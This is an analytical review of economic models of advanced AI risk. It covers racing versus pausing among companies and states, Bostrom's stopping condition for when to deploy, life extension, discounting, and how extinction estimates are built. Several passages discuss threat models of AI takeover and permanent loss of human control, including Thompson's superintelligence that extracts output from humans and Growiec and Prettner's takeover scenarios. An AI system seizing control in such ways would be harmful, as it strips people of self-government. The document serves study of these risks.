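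Secrecy makes it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace, because a company that can develop a system privately for a long time before deploying it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the example, with profits discounted at 12 percent a year and a hazard of 6 percent, the companies can keep to the slower pace only if each sees the other's progress within about 17 months. At a hazard of 10 percent, they can cooperate even with delays of almost eight years, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheater. Inspections and disclosure rules would therefore be most useful where the danger is moderate and companies are most tempted to cheat.

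### Would states agree to stop?

Governments count their citizens' lives as well as profits, so they have more reason for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, with ruinous results for both states. A state that pauses develops AI safely but is more likely to lose to a rival that races.

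Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing control is worth −C. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and more if the loser gets some of the benefits. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large C must be before one of two equally capable states would pause.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
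| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues don't estimate C, but the utility curves used for individuals give a rough estimate. Suppose victory would raise the average citizen's consumption tenfold and defeat would halve it. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth 6.9 after victory, 5 after defeat and 0 after extinction, so C is 5/(6.9 − 5), or 2.6. With log utility, C is 1.8. In the first row of the table, a government that followed its citizens' preferences would therefore pause if it trusted its rival to do the same, and race if it didn't.

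Life extension could end this agreement. If only the winner's citizens got treatment that raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, then with γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, C would fall to 0.5 and both states would race in every row. If the loser's citizens also got the treatment, C would return to 2.6. A promise to share medical advances might do more to prevent a race than a promise to share money, if both sides believed it.

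A gap between the states also makes agreement harder. Suppose one state would win three times out of four if both paused. In the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, the weaker state would now pause only if C were at least 2.9, because it would probably lose if both paused. If C were 2.6, it would race, and the stronger state would race in response.

The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its case for a moratorium depends on the model's assumption that one of the states still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause and wins safely. A permanent ban would deny both states that prize, so these thresholds don't show that states would accept a ban.

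Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried about losing control of AI, citing the first international AI safety summit in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and opinion polls. The American budget cuts that Chevalier describes suggest that this concern doesn't reliably lead to spending. The few leaders who decide may also care more about victory or their place in history than about the citizens whose lives they risk.

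## When to deploy if waiting makes AI safer

A pause is useful only if developers spend the time making AI safer. If AI could also end ageing, a pause means lost lives as well as lost profits. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If a safe launch would have given them centuries more life, each year of delay deprives the people who die that year of those centuries, while each year of safety research makes the launch less likely to kill everyone. In a choice between launching now and never, Bostrom's comparison of 40 remaining years of life without AI with 1,400 after a safe launch favours launching at any extinction risk below 97 percent. Someone who accepts that comparison may still want to wait if the risk is falling.

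### The stopping condition

Suppose people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and discount later years at a yearly rate ρ. The probability p that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a yearly rate k as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀·e^(−kt). With k = 0.2, the risk falls by about 18 percent each year. If a year of life is equally good before and after the launch, a successful launch gives each person the equivalent of V₁ = 1/(ρ + m₁) years enjoyed now.

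By waiting a little longer, say another year, a person gets one more year of ordinary life, worth 1, and lowers the risk at launch by kp, worth kp·V₁. But she may die before the launch, with probability m₀, and she discounts everything after it by a further ρ. These two costs take a fraction m₀ + ρ of the (1 − p)·V₁ she can expect from launching. She is indifferent when

1 + kp·V₁ = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)·V₁

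Dividing by V₁ turns the 1 into ρ + m₁, and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + ρ + m₀)

She should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. Bostrom derives the same condition in an appendix. The table applies the condition to a starting risk of 20 percent, with k = 0.2 and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a safe launch.

| Years left without AI | Risk at launch, ρ = 0 | Wait, ρ = 0 | Wait, ρ = 3% |
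|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.4% | 5.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 40 | 10.8% | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 19.7% | about 4 weeks | 8 months |
| 10 | 20% | none | none |

Launching somewhat earlier or later than the best date reduces her expected years of life only slightly. With 40 years left and no discounting, she can expect 1,120 years of life if the launch is immediate, 1,159 if it comes after 3.1 years, the best date, and 1,070 if it comes after ten years. Compared with launching after 3.1 years, waiting ten years reduces her expected years of life by 8 percent but lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 10.8 to 2.7 percent.

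A planner who repeats the calculation each year won't delay forever, as long as safety research advances. One reader in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper suspected that the planner might always decide to wait three more years if people always have 40 years left on average. But the planner launches once risk falls to a certain level, and each year of research brings that level closer. After one year, the planner has 2.1 years left to wait.

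### Old and young

People with 10 years left to live and people with 60 want different launch dates, and the older group has more at stake. Without discounting, an immediate launch gives both groups 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting five years raises this to about 1,200 for the younger group and lowers it to about 790 for the older group, many of whom would die before the launch.

Bostrom points out that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose. The best date is also earlier under theories of social welfare that give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. By his account, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

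The result could change if a planner counted the old as better off because they have already had more life. Bostrom rejects this with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Both will die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

He also worries that the launch might never happen if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, because each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

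These calculations have a more basic problem with their death rate. Whether waiting another year is worthwhile depends on how many people will die in that year. At Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5 percent, 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the 62 million who actually do.

At the actual worldwide death rate of about 0.8 percent, the planner should launch when the risk falls to 3.4 percent, after almost nine years instead of three. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. A 40-year-old whose death rate doubles every seven years, as in the model by Scott and colleagues, should want to wait 12 or 13 years. In that model, people reach a death rate of 2.5 percent at about age 70.

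All of Bostrom's standard delays use the 2.5 percent death rate, so they are probably too short for most people alive today. One reader complained that his paper takes the position of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. Bostrom does discuss younger people and families, but the death rate he chose gives the complaint some support.

### What makes the best delay long

The best date also depends on what a safe launch would bring. The next table keeps the 20 percent starting risk, k = 0.2 and 40 years left, with a discount rate of 3 percent. The rows with unlimited wealth use Jones's calibration with γ = 2 and ignore ordinary growth during the wait.

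| What a safe launch brings | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited wealth, same lifespan | 3.1% | 9.4 years |
| 20 more years of life | 3.3% | 9.1 years |
| A 1,400-year life | 9.5% | 3.7 years |
| A life that never ends | 9.8% | 3.6 years |
| A 1,400-year life and unlimited wealth | 11.2% | 2.9 years |
| A 1,400-year life, each year twice as good | 15.5% | 1.3 years |

Radical life extension is a strong reason to deploy AI sooner, much stronger than increased wealth. But once people can expect to live for centuries, further increases in lifespan hardly change the best deployment date. If AI only cured diseases and did not affect ageing, people should wait more than twice as long to deploy it as they should if it gave them 1,400-year lives.

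The delay is short when safety research is fast, because the risk soon falls far enough to deploy, and also when research is slow, because each year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that year. With a 20 percent starting risk and no discounting, the longest wait under the stopping condition is about 3.3 years, whatever the rate of progress. With a 50 percent starting risk, the longest wait is 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

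Some of Bostrom's results, which assume equal quality of life before and after, show when the delay becomes very long:

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% start, ρ = 0 | 50% start, ρ = 0 | 95% start, ρ = 0 | 20% start, ρ = 3% | 50% start, ρ = 3% | 95% start, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | never | never |
| 1% | now | now | 31.4 years | now | 29.1 years | 92.9 years |
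| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

His published table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a slip that a reader found by recalculating it.

Delays of decades require a high starting risk and slow safety progress. Discounting makes such delays more common because it lowers the value of the later centuries of an extended life. At a discount rate of 3 percent, launching immediately is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, so a planner facing a 95 percent risk must wait at least until it falls below that level. At Bostrom's death rate and with safety progress of 1 percent a year, nine in ten people now alive would die before the launch.

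### Bostrom's fuller models

If life after the launch is also much better, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. In the example with 40 years left, doubling the quality of life cuts the wait from 3.7 years to 1.3 at a 3 percent discount rate, but only from 3.1 to 3.0 without discounting. However good life would be afterwards, she should still wait if the risk is above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), or 22 percent here, because waiting would improve her chance of reaching it.

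Bostrom then assumes that added years of life have diminishing value, using his curve with a = 0.26, which makes people more cautious. If life is twice as good after the launch, the discount rate is 3 percent and risk falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent, and from zero to about a year for a starting risk of 20 percent. Even after the 8.4-year wait, people launch at a risk of about 21 percent, which many would find alarming.

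So far, safety research has advanced at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go much faster once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. The easy improvements would soon run out. He divides the period after the system is ready into four stages. The table's last column applies the stopping condition to each stage, assuming a 3 percent discount rate and equal quality of life.

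| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Launch if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 1.9% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 7.1% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 22.8% |
| Fourth | no end | 2% | 32.3% |

If a system starts with a 20 percent risk, research lowers that to 13.9 percent by the end of the first stage and 10.5 percent by the end of the second. Both figures are too high to justify launching while research is still reducing the risk quickly. Progress slows in the third stage, which makes 10.5 percent acceptable, so the system launches after 1.3 years. Bostrom's fuller model gives the same date. At a starting risk of 80 percent, his planner waits 6.3 years, until the end of the third stage.

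This is why Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. If the planner could have the system today instead, his model favours taking it and pausing for 1.3 years, even though the five years of research beforehand would also have made the launch safer.

Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on developers being able to pause before launch. With the pause, the faster route ends in a launch at 10.5 percent risk. If competition forces a launch as soon as the system is ready, the risk is 20 percent on the faster route and 11.8 percent on the slower one. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Developers who followed his advice to hurry might then be unable to pause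 as he recommends.

He also models safety tests. The planner considers the system's risk equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so the test can identify very risky systems but barely distinguishes between these two.

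In the scenario where the system is ready now and later research is slow, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. The planner launches after 1.4 years on average if the system began with a 1 percent risk, and after 8.9 years if it began at 99 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results make further waiting unnecessary. These results assume that whoever controls the launch would act on a bad test result.

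Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice. It might come too early, push development into military programmes or less cautious countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden once it ended. A reader replied that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is fair as a matter of definition, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance that it fails.

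### Objections and replies

Several readers objected that people might get much longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom includes cases where this happens but doesn't estimate how likely it is. One reader found this a glaring gap in a paper that models safety research in such detail. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace. He says that if people expected age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. He is less hopeful about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), since hardly anyone has signed up for it.

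The stopping condition can include the chance that somebody cures ageing without superintelligence. Suppose this chance is c per year, and that after such a cure people could wait until launching was safe. The chance of a cure then has exactly the same effect as faster safety research, and the launch risk becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(k + c + ρ + m₀). With k = 0.2 and no discounting, a 2 percent yearly chance of a cure lengthens the wait only from 3.1 to 3.5 years. The chance of a cure matters more when safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k = 0.01, people should launch immediately if there is no chance of another cure, but wait 12 years if the yearly chance is 2 percent.

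The most common complaint was that the paper leaves out future people. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, and that working out what it implies is useful to people who give it some weight. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a deniability clause. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later.

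Launching somewhat later than the best date reduces people's life expectancy only slightly, so even modest concern for future generations delays the best date considerably. One reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

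A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would ignore individual deaths and compare safety progress with other threats of extinction. If those threats pose a total hazard of M a year, she should launch when the risk from AI, p, equals M/(k + M). With M at 0.1 percent a year and k = 0.2, she would wait 18.5 years, until the risk was 0.5 percent. Bostrom attributes this kind of comparison to a 2021 model by Binder.

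Readers also questioned the inputs, above all the life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom admits that he chose this figure somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. It has little effect on timing, since even an endless life would shorten the wait only from 3.1 years to 2.9. Assumptions about who benefits matter more. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

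Failure could also be worse than death. One reader feared permanent servitude to AI or to the few people who control it. If the bad outcome were as much worse than death as a 1,400-year life is better, the acceptable launch risk would halve to 5.4 percent and the wait would be six and a half years.

Haggstrom also objects that almost nobody has agreed to the gamble. He thinks most people would reject any substantial risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000, although he cites no survey. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told a reader with a similar concern that one can analyse the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it, and that the actual process will probably be far from ideal. This answers a complaint about the mathematics but doesn't show that anyone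 has the right to launch. A patient can refuse surgery that her doctors recommend, but people who object to superintelligence would face the risk anyway.

### Models that start elsewhere

*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), as Bostrom summarises it, treats safety as a luxury that people value more as they get richer. Depending on the curvature of the utility function, a rich society may therefore do best to slow its growth or shift research towards saving lives. A society that waits to deploy AI may get richer in the meantime, and would then accept less risk for further wealth.

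Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger that accumulates while a system of a given capability is in use from the danger that comes with each step to a more capable system. He notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) also separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. In Bostrom's basic model, all the danger from AI comes at launch, so the only deaths during a delay are from ordinary causes.

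Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining steps to superintelligence carry a total hazard of 0.1 however fast they are taken, and that the systems already in use carry a hazard of 0.02 a year. If the steps take five years, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If they take ten years and nothing else changes, it is 26 percent, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. If the slower pace let researchers halve both hazards throughout, it would be 14 percent. In this example, slowing down reduces the risk only if researchers use the extra time to lower the hazards enough to offset the longer exposure.

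Waiting can also help when research makes no progress, because people may find out how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the adoption of a technology while society is still learning about its harms. Suppose the risk is either zero or 40 percent, with equal probability, and a year of limited use would show which. For someone with 40 years left who doesn't discount the future, learning first and then choosing the best date to deploy gives 1,204 expected years of life. Without learning, the most she can expect is 1,159. Gan's short descriptions of these two papers mention risk and learning, but not longer lives.

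In his own model, delay hurts customers, who get fewer AI services and get them later. He doesn't convert services and risk into a common unit. Instead, he asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below about 1 percent and to have development catch up by a deadline. The deadline allows a twelve-month delay, roughly the time a rival would need to overtake a leader that had stopped.

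In his scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. The most capable system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. That takes at least 17 months, even with all of a company's computing power.

In Gan's solution, the company does only safety research at first, then follows its original development path. Available computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can develop at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both conditions, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received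 in the first two years.

Gan's early pause conflicts with Bostrom's late one. Research may be more productive later, as Bostrom expects, but it can't undo danger that people have already faced. If intermediate systems are already dangerous and the whole pause is saved for the end, risk would exceed the ceiling before the pause began.

Gan's case for delay would hold even if AI extended people's lives. Suppose a loss of control would kill everyone, and a safe launch would immediately prevent all ordinary deaths. About 62 million people would then die during a one-year delay, but cutting the risk of losing control from 75 to 8 percent would save more than five billion lives on average.

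Those numbers depend on how much safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan bases his central estimate on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If research turned out to be less than 57 percent as productive as he estimates, no policy could keep both promises, and the regulator would have to choose between a more dangerous system and a longer delay.

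## Modelling choices that decide the answer

In the calculations above, the highest extinction risk that people should accept ranges from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent. Disagreements about values explain some of that range. Much of the rest comes from technical assumptions that look harmless, such as the level of consumption a modeller assumes after extinction.

### Extinction as the worst recession

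In many economic models, a disaster lowers consumption, and the easiest way to add extinction is to let consumption fall to zero. But with log utility, or any γ above 1, the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity, and minus infinity multiplied by a one-in-a-trillion probability is still minus infinity. Using any technology that could conceivably kill everyone therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity. So does doing without it, since an asteroid could also kill everyone, and the model can't rank the two options.

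Modelling extinction as a small positive level of consumption, rather than zero, avoids the infinity, but the answer then depends on the level chosen. In the single gamble with γ = 2 and unlimited consumption as the prize, the risk cutoff equals that level as a share of today's consumption. Treating extinction as a fall to 1 percent of today's consumption therefore implies that people should accept a risk of up to 1 percent. The table gives the cutoffs for a tenfold gain in consumption.

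| Consumption entered for extinction | Cutoff with γ = 2 | Cutoff with log utility |
|---|---|---|
| One-seventh of today's | 13% | 54% |
| One-hundredth | 0.9% | 33% |
| One-millionth | 0.00009% | 14% |
| Zero | no risk acceptable | no risk acceptable |

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, take this number from what people pay for safety. If a statistical life is worth s times a person's lifetime consumption, they treat her death as equivalent to a fall in her consumption to a fraction ε of its former level:

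ε = [1 + s(γ − 1)]^(−1/(γ − 1))

They set s at 7, so ε is one-eighth when γ is 2. With Jones's value of 6, ε would be one-seventh, which is also where the curve 7 − 1/c reaches zero. Setting the utility of death at zero and adding a constant to the utility function therefore gives the same cutoffs as this method. Neither method is reliable for poor people. At γ = 4, the formula equates death with a fall to 36 percent of normal consumption, or about $14,500 a year in the United States, but few Americans would rather die than live on that amount.

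The method does show how much counting lost lives as lost output can understate the harm. With γ = 2, a pandemic that killed 5 percent of people and left the survivors' consumption unchanged would be as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. Modelling it as a 5 percent fall in consumption would understate the harm more than sixfold.

The value of preventing one disaster also depends on which others are possible. Martin and Pindyck estimate that removing the risk of pandemics like the 1918 influenza would be worth around 10 percent of consumption every year, and that about two-fifths of this value exists only because economic disasters are possible too. People who may become poor have more to lose from a second disaster. But paying to prevent one disaster leaves less money for preventing the next. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) gives an example with five possible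 catastrophes, each worth averting by itself, in which society may do best to avert only three. A model with AI as the only danger leaves out both effects.

They also warn against adding up the value of statistical lives over a whole population. Doing so values American lives at about $3,000 trillion. Americans couldn't pay that much to save themselves, because it is nearly four times the assumed present value of US GDP over the next 40 years.

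### The dismal theorem

Infinite losses can also come from uncertainty about how bad a disaster might be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today to provide one more unit, with certainty, in about two centuries. If future consumption is C and today's is 1, the answer is

β · E[C^(−γ)]

where β discounts the future and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known spread. The average is then finite, because disastrously low values of C are extremely rare.

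But researchers have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but makes extreme outcomes much more likely. In a typical case, a fall in log C of 20 might be about 2,000 times less likely than a fall of 10, but with γ = 2 it would make a unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable than the smaller fall would. Each further step down adds more to the average value of a unit of consumption than the one before, so the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. More data makes disasters look less likely, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

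Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Robert Pindyck objected that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense, and that capping it keeps the average finite even when extreme outcomes are fairly likely.

Weitzman had anticipated such repairs and used one himself, a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He argued that the answer then depends on this minimum, which he tied to the value of survival, measured as a multiple of consumption. With a multiple of 1,000 and γ = 2, people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. By the same formula, they should give up 33 percent with a multiple of 100 and 3 percent with a multiple of 6.

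Weitzman suggests valuing an ordinary human life at 100 times one year's consumption, and civilisation at a much larger multiple. Jones's figure of 6 is a multiple of consumption over all the remaining years of life. The smaller figure is right if people would sacrifice consumption for the rest of their lives. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particulars.

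He listed "runaway computer systems" among a few dangers that might rival climate change, though his intuition was that none was nearly as critical. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers have plenty of data on them. Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so by that standard AI should have worried him more.

His formula still doesn't carry over to sudden extinction. It gives a unit of consumption its highest value in worlds where people have fallen below the minimum. With a minimum of 1 percent of today's consumption and γ = 2, a dollar in such a world counts 10,000 times as much as a dollar today. A 1 percent chance of that world would therefore outweigh ordinary life a hundredfold in any choice between investments. That may be right if the survivors are starving and the dollar would feed them, but after extinction nobody can spend the dollar, so its value should be zero.

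### Infinite gains

Infinite benefits cause the opposite problem. With γ at 1 or below, unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, and so does an endless life if people don't discount the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of either benefit counts as much as a guarantee, because the expected value is infinite in both cases. If two policies each offer some chance of an infinite gain, the model can't rank them, even if one is a thousand times more likely to kill everyone.

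Growiec and Prettner point out that output can't physically become infinite, which rules out infinite consumption. Under log utility, consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^258 to justify a 99 percent risk of death, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But a trillionfold gain would still justify an 82 percent risk, so physical limits don't make the conclusion much more acceptable.

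A utility ceiling keeps the acceptable risk much lower, but it fits history badly. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth makes a year of life only one-sixth better than the average American's year today. The same utility curve implies that the average American in 1870, with about an eighteenth of today's income, had a life far worse than death, which we know of no reason to believe. The curve may be too steep at low incomes, in which case it may also flatten too quickly at high ones.

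Discounting gives an endless life a finite value. But at 3 percent a year, a death 400 years from now would count about 1/160,000 as much as a death today, merely because it comes later.

A positive death hazard seems the most natural remedy, since people who don't age can still have accidents. It makes life expectancy finite but does little to limit the risk a person would accept. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left would accept a 99.996 percent risk of death for a chance at a life expectancy of a million years.

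Uncertainty about the hazard can make life expectancy infinite again. The 1,400-year life assumes a yearly death hazard of 0.07 percent. If that figure is only an average, and the true hazard is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.14 percent, life expectancy is infinite, because hazards close to zero imply enormously long lives. Growiec and Prettner note a similar case in which humanity is certain to die out eventually but still has an infinite expected lifespan. For the individual, assuming a minimum hazard of 0.001 percent lowers life expectancy to about 3,600 years. No one has evidence on which minimum is right, so a modeller should report results for several.

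### Once, every year or with every advance

The same forecast of extinction risk can imply enormously different amounts of future to protect, depending on how long the risk lasts. A forecaster who puts a 5 percent chance on extinction by 2100 may expect one dangerous transition followed by safety, in which case 95 percent of the value of the long-run future remains. Or she may expect the danger to continue at the same yearly rate, about 0.07 percent, in which case humanity would last another 1,440 years on average.

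A model can tie extinction risk to time, with a fixed hazard each year, or to each advance in AI, however long the advance takes. Raising consumption tenfold takes 23 years at 10 percent growth and 11.5 years at 20 percent. With a yearly hazard of 1 percent, the faster growth cuts the total risk from 21 to 11 percent. If the risk depends only on how far AI advances, it is the same at both growth rates. Assuming a fixed yearly hazard therefore favours speed before the modeller has considered any evidence about whether haste makes AI less safe.

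Many models also use a single best guess for the yearly hazard, which works over a few years but fails over longer periods. The table compares a known hazard of 1 percent with an even chance that the hazard is 0 or 2 percent.

| Years from now | Chance of survival, known 1% | Chance of survival, 0% or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% |

Suppose the annual extinction hazard is constant but unknown, with an even chance of being zero or 2 percent. Humanity would probably not survive a century of the 2 percent hazard, so anyone alive after a century should be 88 percent confident that the hazard is zero and expect a risk of about 0.24 percent in the following year. Uncertainty about a constant hazard therefore has the same effect as a hazard that falls over time. With pure time preference of 1 percent, humanity's future is worth 67 years of present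 wellbeing under this uncertain hazard, compared with 50 under a known hazard of 1 percent. Modellers should calculate the value of the future under each possible hazard and then average those values.

For a one-off risk, averaging the probabilities first is harmless. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent should make a single, irreversible choice as if it were 10 percent, although she has more reason to look for further evidence than someone who knows it is 10 percent.

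### Outcomes that come together

Jones observes that AI seems most likely to endanger humanity in the circumstances where it would raise living standards most. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, so a modeller can't raise the probability of such growth without also changing the probability of extinction.

Similar extinction risks can also go with very different chances of an AI-run world of abundance, so someone deciding whether to build AI needs to know both. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative cases, each of their four events has a probability of one half, which gives a 19 percent chance of extinction and a 6 percent chance of abundance. In another, AI that outperforms people is certain to arrive and has an 80 percent chance of taking over, and each later failure has a 10 percent chance. The chance of extinction is then 15 percent and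 the chance of abundance is 65 percent.

Treating wealth and long life as independent can mislead a saver too. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 40 percent chance of a tenfold rise in consumption and a 40 percent chance of a 1,400-year life. If the two are independent, she has a 24 percent chance of living for centuries without becoming rich. A dollar would then be worth 4.7 times as much to her as in an ordinary life, as calculated earlier for someone living on an annuity. That outcome accounts for about three-quarters of the value of her savings. If long life comes only with abundance, that outcome is impossible, and 99 percent of the value comes from ordinary life. The truth probably lies between these cases, since AI could cure ageing and still leave many people without wages.

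### Losing control without dying out

Many models use one number for both extinction and the permanent loss of human control, though losing control could be better or much worse than death. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence with no concern for people might still leave them alive because it could gain from what they produce, as a ruler gains from taxing his subjects. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, taking everything would drive them away. If they can't leave, a patient AI still takes only part of their output, so that they keep producing. Even an AI with no lasting interest in people might pay them in advance, because they could threaten to produce only enough to live on.

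In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares little about the future. But each form of restraint depends on people producing something the AI wants. Growiec and Prettner expect machines to eventually outcompete people at everything. An AI could then gain more by using people's land and energy for machines instead, and the comparison with taxpayers would fail.

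The next table uses the single gamble again, with γ = 2 and unlimited consumption if it succeeds. It shows how the highest acceptable chance of failure depends on what happens if the gamble fails.

| If the gamble fails | Utility per year | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives on half of today's consumption | 5 | 50% |
| Everyone lives on a fifth of today's consumption | 2 | 20% |
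| Extinction | 0 | 14% |
| A life as bad as the best life is good | −7 | 7% |
| A life ten times worse than that | −70 | 1.3% |

The first two rows include only lost consumption. People who lived comfortably but could never again govern themselves might consider their loss much greater than that, and we can't estimate how much greater from data on wages and safety.

Outcomes worse than death also bring back the problem that Weitzman found. A model that treats death as the worst possible outcome limits how bad things can get. If people might suffer for centuries with no way to die, there is no obvious limit, and the most extreme scenario can decide the result even if its probability is tiny. Leaving these outcomes out gives them no weight, so the modeller should include them separately and show how the answer changes as they become more likely or more severe.

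### What people estimate

Published estimates of the danger cover different events and periods. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 percent when the question concerned future AI advances in general, and 10 percent when it concerned people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is narrower and can't be more likely than the first, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered. A modeller who enters either figure as the probability that everyone dies is also counting disempowerment that people survive.

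Growiec and Prettner report that in a more recent forecast, from March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They also quote a warning that this is probably too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival would lose no points, since nobody would be left to score them.

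Individual estimates differ far more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives less than 0.01 percent, a group of forecasters with strong track records 0.38 percent, Amodei 10 to 25 percent, Geoffrey Hinton about 50 percent and Yudkowsky over 95 percent. Growiec and Prettner take these from a website run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the estimates don't share a definition or a time frame. Field, whom they cite, traces part of the disagreement to how familiar experts are with the main arguments about AI safety, and finds that one camp sees AI as a tool people can control while another sees it as an agent they can't control.

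Another choice is how to combine the estimates. If nine people say 1 percent and one says 90 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is almost 10 percent. For a one-off decision, expected utility uses the mean, provided all ten people deserve equal trust, so one confident pessimist can change the decision.

### Should models leave these numbers out?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring all such estimates, because economists usually calibrate models to data, and there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk of extinction. A precise result from a guessed input can make the guess look like a finding. Some economists also think that fears of extinction and hopes of explosive growth are both hugely exaggerated.

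The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and expect people to stay in control of it. They argue that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor an established theory to base them on. Instead, they want governments to prepare for a wide range of problems.

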